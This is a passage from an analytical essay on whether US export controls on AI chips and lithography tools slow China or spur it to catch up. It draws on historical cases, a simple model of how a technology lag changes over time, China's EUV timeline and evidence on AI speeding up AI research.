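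These studies have limited value for judging today's controls on AI chips. None of them isolates the effect of the October 2022 rules, which covered a whole country and some of the hardest products in the world to replace. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress, because a toolmaker may gain less from a hundred etching patents than from one machine that runs reliably for a year.

A sanctioned company can grow without innovating if the state protects it. Liu and colleagues cite research by the economist Dzhamilya Nigmatulina, which found that Russian companies sanctioned after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 did better afterwards because the government subsidised them.

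### Two experiments from the cotton industry

Wars have twice disrupted the cotton trade in ways that let economists test the two helpful mechanisms separately. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade largely kept British cotton yarn, then the cheapest and most advanced, out of the French Empire. The blockade protected some regions much better than others because smuggling routes shifted. The economist Réka Juhász compared these regions in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) and found that the better-protected ones built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their advantage in spinning long after the wars. Liu and colleagues cite the study as a precedent for their own results.

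The French case is good evidence that a guaranteed market helps domestic producers. Local spinners got customers whom British competition would otherwise have taken, as a Chinese toolmaker does after a ban. But French mills were adopting existing machines that local workshops could build, and an EUV machine is far harder to copy. The French blockade also kept out a finished product rather than the machines for making it, so it is closer to Beijing's limits on purchases of Nvidia's H200 than to American controls on lithography.

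A shortage can change what people invent, as it did in Britain during the American Civil War. From 1861 the war cut off most of the American cotton that British mills depended on, so the mills had to use more Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to process. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), the economist Walker Hanlon found that British inventors responded with new technology for preparing Indian cotton. As the machines improved, the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level, even though far more of it was available.

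Chinese engineers are doing something similar when they use DUV machines to print patterns meant for EUV, or design models for weaker chips. But Britain had the best textile engineers in the world and only had to adapt to a poorer material, while China has to catch up with the leading toolmakers using poorer equipment. Hanlon's result also concerns the direction of invention, so it does not show that a shortage increases the total amount, and workarounds take engineers' time away from other work.

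### Do the controls backfire?

Those who believe that the controls backfire argue that they push Chinese chipmakers towards domestic suppliers. Beijing spent heavily on domestic toolmakers for years, but Chinese factories kept buying better machines from abroad. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS argue that the controls may now be producing the shift to Chinese equipment that decades of industrial policy could not. Each purchase of a Chinese machine gives a Chinese company money and experience that would otherwise have gone to an American, Dutch or Japanese one. American toolmakers have told CSIS that their sales in China are still rising, but much more slowly than they would if Chinese chipmakers were not replacing their equipment. Once the Chinese machines are good enough, lifting the controls will not bring those customers back. On this view, the United States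 is giving up lasting influence over Chinese chipmaking in return for a temporary delay.

Supporters of the controls can reply that China was going to replace foreign machines anyway, and would have done so faster with foreign help. According to CSIS's equipment study, the United States put no export controls on the machines for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and brought more than 60 local suppliers into its global supply chain. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, which reportedly employ most of its early Chinese staff. Selling freely to China therefore does not keep it dependent. Controls at least make China learn without help from the leading foreign companies, and they have kept EUV machines out of its factories while AI has become much more important.

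The two sides disagree about whether Chinese factories would have switched to domestic tools without the controls. The low share of Chinese tools before 2022 suggests they would not have switched soon. The solar industry suggests they would have switched eventually, but solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, so the comparison is loose. The two sides also disagree about whether guaranteed customers help a toolmaker more than losing foreign parts and advice hurts it. The company studies suggest this depends on how much the toolmaker had relied on foreign help.

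Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept that the controls have limited China's advanced chipmaking for now and slowed its deployment of large AI models. Supporters of the controls can accept that China is trying harder than before. Suppose a ban immediately reduces a domestic industry's capability by 30% but raises its annual growth from 15% to 25%. After three years the industry is 10% less capable than it would have been, and after six years it is 15% more capable. Someone planning for the next decade would call this ban a mistake, even if they agreed on these figures with someone who called it a success because they expected AI to be decisive within three years.

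CSIS's equipment study suggests that each side is partly right, but about different periods. The controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened the Chinese government and Chinese companies, but still let Chinese toolmakers buy American components and advice. The controls thus brought these toolmakers customers without doing them much damage, which is the worst combination for a country trying to keep its lead. By 2022 China was already almost as determined as it could be, so the broader controls added little motivation while taking away much of the foreign help. The toolmakers' research spending has grown more slowly since 2021, which fits this account but also fits the simpler explanation that Chinese factories had stockpiled foreign machines and temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones.

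## How long does a technology lead last against a state programme?

A technology lead can last indefinitely, because it ends only if the follower advances faster than the leader for long enough. State programmes have often reached a fixed goal, such as a first atomic bomb, within about ten years, but they have done worse at catching up with products that keep improving. China roughly kept pace with the United States in stealth fighters for twenty years without catching up. China's EUV project could meet its deadline and still be about twenty years behind ASML. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, but a lead of months matters more if AI is speeding up AI research.

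### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the follower covers *s* years of the leader's past progress in each calendar year. The leader moves on by one year in the same time, so:

change in lag per year = 1 − *s*

If *s* is greater than 1, the follower eventually draws level:

years to parity = starting lag ÷ (*s* − 1)

If a follower starts five years behind and *s* is 1.5, it covers 1.5 years of the leader's progress each year. The lag therefore shrinks by half a year annually and disappears after ten years. If *s* is 0.8, the lag grows by a fifth of a year annually. After ten years the follower is seven years behind, even though its own products have improved a great deal.

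A fixed goal is easier to reach than a moving one because the leader's later progress doesn't matter. The time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level is the starting lag divided by *s*.

| Years of progress covered per year (*s*) | Time to match what the leader has today | Time to draw level with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 years 4 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 5 years | never |
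| 0.8 | 6 years 3 months | never |

Even the slowest follower in the table reached the fixed goal, as China did when it tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States.

Governments can also change a lag immediately by changing what companies may sell. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a loosening of the American rules cuts the performance gap between restricted and permitted Nvidia chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, as they found, the permitted chips' lag falls from about six and a half years to just over two and a half. This reduction requires no progress by Chinese engineers, and the American government could reverse it just as quickly.

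### The advantage of coming second

An older tradition in economics holds that followers should usually have an *s* above 1. Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness". A latecomer can use the leader's research without paying for it, avoid the leader's mistakes, and spend what it saves on improving the product.

In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships were British-made. Japanese engineers bought foreign ships, tested them thoroughly and improved on them, and by 1913 Japan had two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts (Gilli and Gilli, 2019, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*).

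Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, attributes forty years of Chinese growth to the latecomer's advantage, combined with a capable state and market forces, according to Pekingnology's *Justin Yifu Lin*.

This advantage should shrink as the follower catches up, because less remains to copy. Zilibotti (2017) accordingly distinguishes growth that comes from adopting foreign technology from growth that comes from innovation. The lag model can include this effect. Suppose a follower's own research would move it forward at 0.8 times the leader's speed, and each year of lag adds 0.1 by giving it more to copy:

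*s* = 0.8 + 0.1 × lag

When the lag is five years, *s* is 1.3 and the follower gains quickly, but by the time the lag has shrunk to two years, *s* has fallen to 1 and the follower stops gaining. It then stays two years behind unless its own research improves. These invented numbers illustrate why fast early progress is poor evidence that a follower will catch up. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by several months since 2023 and may have stopped gaining for this reason, though a shortage of compute could produce the same pattern.

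### Has imitation become harder?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who research military technology, argue that latecomers have lost most of their advantage in advanced weapons since 1914. Their first reason is that weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Any two parts can interfere with each other, so the number of possible conflicts grows with the square of the number of parts. An aircraft with a thousand times as many parts has about a million times as many possible conflicts.

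An imitator now needs far more absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, and ordinary industry no longer provides it. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today, three screw heads that stick out by less than three millimetres can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, and few commercial factories work that precisely. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union solved that problem by buying better machines in the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, which complicates the example.

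Gilli and Gilli also argue that the necessary knowledge has become harder to steal. Much of it is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew. Even the United States repeatedly failed to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

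If these premises are right, a country can no longer copy an advanced weapon quickly and cheaply by spending money and stealing blueprints. Gilli and Gilli leave open the possibility of catching up, but say that the follower has to go through much of the same trial and error as the leader.

They test the argument by comparing Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's response to the American F-22 stealth fighter.

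| | Germany and *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's product enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's access to foreign technology | Limited, and often unused | Stolen files, a crashed stealth aircraft, foreign engines and advisers |
| Result | Roughly equal ships in three to five years | J-20 fighter in service in 2017, still inferior |

Germany caught up even though its own navy hindered the effort. The navy had known about the British concept since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs, and its chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, obstructed research on turbines. But by 1911 German companies were making turbines as good as British ones. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.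 Hit rates also depend on crews and weather, but a large technical gap would probably have shown up in them.

China had much more help. Between 2007 and 2011 its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. It also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Yet China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, has small wings near its nose that make it easier to detect, and its engines were too weak. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but one of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s at a Chinese air show in 2018 flew with Russian engines.

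Even with all this help, China developed the J-20 no faster than the United States developed the F-22. Each took about twenty years, the F-22 from the mid-1980s to 2005 and the J-20 from the late 1990s to 2017. China started and finished about twelve years later, so its *s* in the lag model was roughly 1, and probably lower because the J-20 was worse than the F-22 when it entered service. Espionage may have helped China keep pace, but it did not shorten the lag.

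The evidence on cost is less convincing. Gilli and Gilli put China's saving per aircraft at 14–20%, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16–30%. The price of one aircraft is also a poor measure of development costs, the expense that imitation is supposed to save.

### Objections and later evidence

Two cases are a small sample, and these differ in technology as well as date. *Dreadnought* combined turbines, guns and armour that had recently become available, whereas the F-22 needed technologies that no other industry used. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, accepted the argument for the most advanced systems but pointed out that export controls, intellectual property and the arms trade also affect how weapons spread.

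Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose work Gilli and Gilli criticise, had argued that copying a specific technology is not difficult and warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the same journal as the original article. Horowitz's earlier argument fits Russia's drones well, since their makers use commercial processors and published AI models, but it fits jet engines badly because few companies anywhere can make good ones.

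Farley also objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may be worth little when aircraft must hide from an opponent's radar, because a tiny defect can give them away. They added that stealth had spread very slowly. A Soviet physicist published the underlying theory in 1962, yet thirty years after the American B-2 stealth bomber entered service, no other country had an equivalent.

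Their reply is strong for a war between China and the United States, but most of China's neighbours do not have the F-22. An inferior stealth fighter could still give China a large advantage over their older aircraft.

China has made progress since Gilli and Gilli's article appeared. It flew J-20s with Chinese engines at its 2021 air show, and it has developed another stealth fighter, the J-35A. The article was too pessimistic if read as a prediction that China would make no further progress on engines. But neither development shows that China has matched the F-22, which the United States stopped making in 2011.

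China is also trying to make the American lead in stealth aircraft less useful by improving its ability to detect them, which would reduce its need to build equally good ones. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes how China's air defences combine data from low-frequency radars, passive detectors and satellites in shared command centres. The individual technologies are unproven or seriously limited, but an analyst quoted in the article considers the combination formidable.

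### How far behind is China in EUV?

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to EUV lithography better than to almost any weapon, because the machines are extremely complex and much of the knowledge needed to make them is tacit. China's project therefore depends heavily on former ASML engineers.

Applying the lag model requires correct dates for ASML's progress. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, says the company assigned a small team to build a prototype in 2001 and shipped its first prototypes in 2006. A research centre in New York State used one to make the first full-field test chips in 2008. ASML delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and its first production model in 2013. The first commercial products with EUV chips, two Samsung phones, came out in 2019. ASML therefore took 13 years to get from prototype to commercial chips. A Reuters report carried by Daily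 Sabah dates the first working prototype to 2001, which would make the gap 18 years.

China had a prototype in early 2025 and aims to make working chips by 2028, though 2030 is more realistic. The estimated lag depends on which of ASML's milestones these dates are compared with. Where the table gives two figures, they are for 2028 and 2030.

| Comparison | Lag in 2025 | ASML progress covered | *s* | Lag at the target date |
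|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype in 2001, commercial chips in 2019 | 24 years | 18 years | 6 or 3.6 | 9 or 11 years |
| Prototype in 2006, commercial chips in 2019 | 19 years | 13 years | 4.3 or 2.6 | 9 or 11 years |
| Prototype in 2006, test chips in 2008 | 19 years | 2 years | 0.7 or 0.4 | 20 or 22 years |

China's target is probably better compared with what ASML's prototype achieved in 2008 than with the commercial chips Samsung sold in 2019, because TrendForce (2025) describes the target as functional chips from a prototype. The comparison with commercial chips makes China look extremely fast, but measured against the 2008 prototype, China could meet its target and still fall slightly further behind.

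The starting point is uncertain too. ASML elsewhere calls its 2010 machine the first prototype, which would put China only 15 years behind in 2025. But China's machine had not printed any chips by the end of 2025, so 2006 is the better match.

The test-chip comparison may underestimate China. Its first working chips could be much better than the test chips of 2008, since its engineers know which designs succeeded. Some of ASML's 13 years also passed while the industry improved the masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software that chipmakers needed to use EUV in products. China can learn from that work, although it would still have to make or import the materials.

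However, China probably still has the slowest part of the work ahead. ASML took nine years to get from its first machine at a chipmaker to the first commercial product, largely because the machines were not productive enough. Its engineers struggled to raise the light source to 250 watts, the power at which a machine could process 125 wafers an hour. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the research from 2012, and suppliers in several countries developed the parts. China's prototype contains salvaged ASML parts, so China reached this stage partly by using ASML's later progress.

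ASML's experience also shows that target dates can be far too optimistic. Jos Benschop, whom the company hired in 1997 to start its EUV programme, predicted that EUV would be in volume production by 2006, which was 13 years too early. If China gets a viable machine only in 2036, which would be consistent with the doubts of the experts Jo interviewed, it will be 17 years behind the first commercial EUV chips. It will have taken 11 years to make the progress that took ASML 13, so its *s* would be about 1.2. That is a respectable pace, but closing the gap would take many more decades.

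ASML has also kept improving its machines. Its newer EUV model has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which by the standard formula allows features 40% smaller. This matters a great deal if China's chipmakers have to compete with TSMC, but hardly at all if China only wants enough EUV machines to make good military processors.

### What is a lead in AI worth?

The value of a lead in AI also depends on whether the goal is fixed, as in translating military documents, or changes with what an opponent does, as in cyber operations.

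When progress speeds up, a constant lag in time can also mean a growing gap in capability. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the length of tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months for newer models. A follower seven months behind could complete tasks half as long as the leader's at the old rate, but only about a quarter as long at the new one.

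AI may now be causing such an acceleration. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

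The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on this index at 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is less sure about late 2025, when other causes probably contributed more.

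The true speed-up could be much smaller. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models, and different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

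But suppose the leader's speed does double, while a follower six months behind continues at the old speed. The gap in capability starts growing immediately, but the follower remains six months behind at first.

| Months since the leader sped up | Lag | Gap, in months of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 |
| 6 | 6 months | 12 |
| 12 | 9 months | 18 |
| 18 | 12 months | 24 |

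If a leader six months ahead doubles its speed and the follower does not, the follower spends the next six months covering progress that the leader made at the old speed. During that time the lag stays at six months while the gap in progress doubles. A government that watched only the lag would notice the change half a year late. If the follower also doubled its speed after those six months, the lag would stay at six months, but the gap would remain twice as large as before.

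Chinese developers can use AI in their research too, but they have fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more research labour, including AI, can make up for scarce compute. The two substitute for each other fairly easily in its baseline model, but not in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second version is closer to the truth, automated researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A compute shortage would then slow the leader too, but it would hurt China more. Even if the baseline model is right, automated researchers need chips to run on.

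A lead does not necessarily keep growing, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or training compute. In its models, AI finds better algorithms, which make it more capable of finding further improvements. The process can still slow down if new ideas become harder to find or if one step depends on something AI cannot speed up, which would give a follower time to catch up.

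Published methods and open-weight models also help followers. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and get the same performance its developer achieved, without knowing how to train it. Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge therefore applies much less to published models than to the machines that make chips. Followers can also use published methods, as Sber did with DeepSeek's designs.

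This limits Russia's lag behind China more than China's lag behind the United States, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest American models are closed. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it considers its methods worth protecting. Chinese companies can learn from American models by distillation, but only after those models go on sale. If an American company first uses a new model in its own research for several months, competitors cannot distil it during that time.
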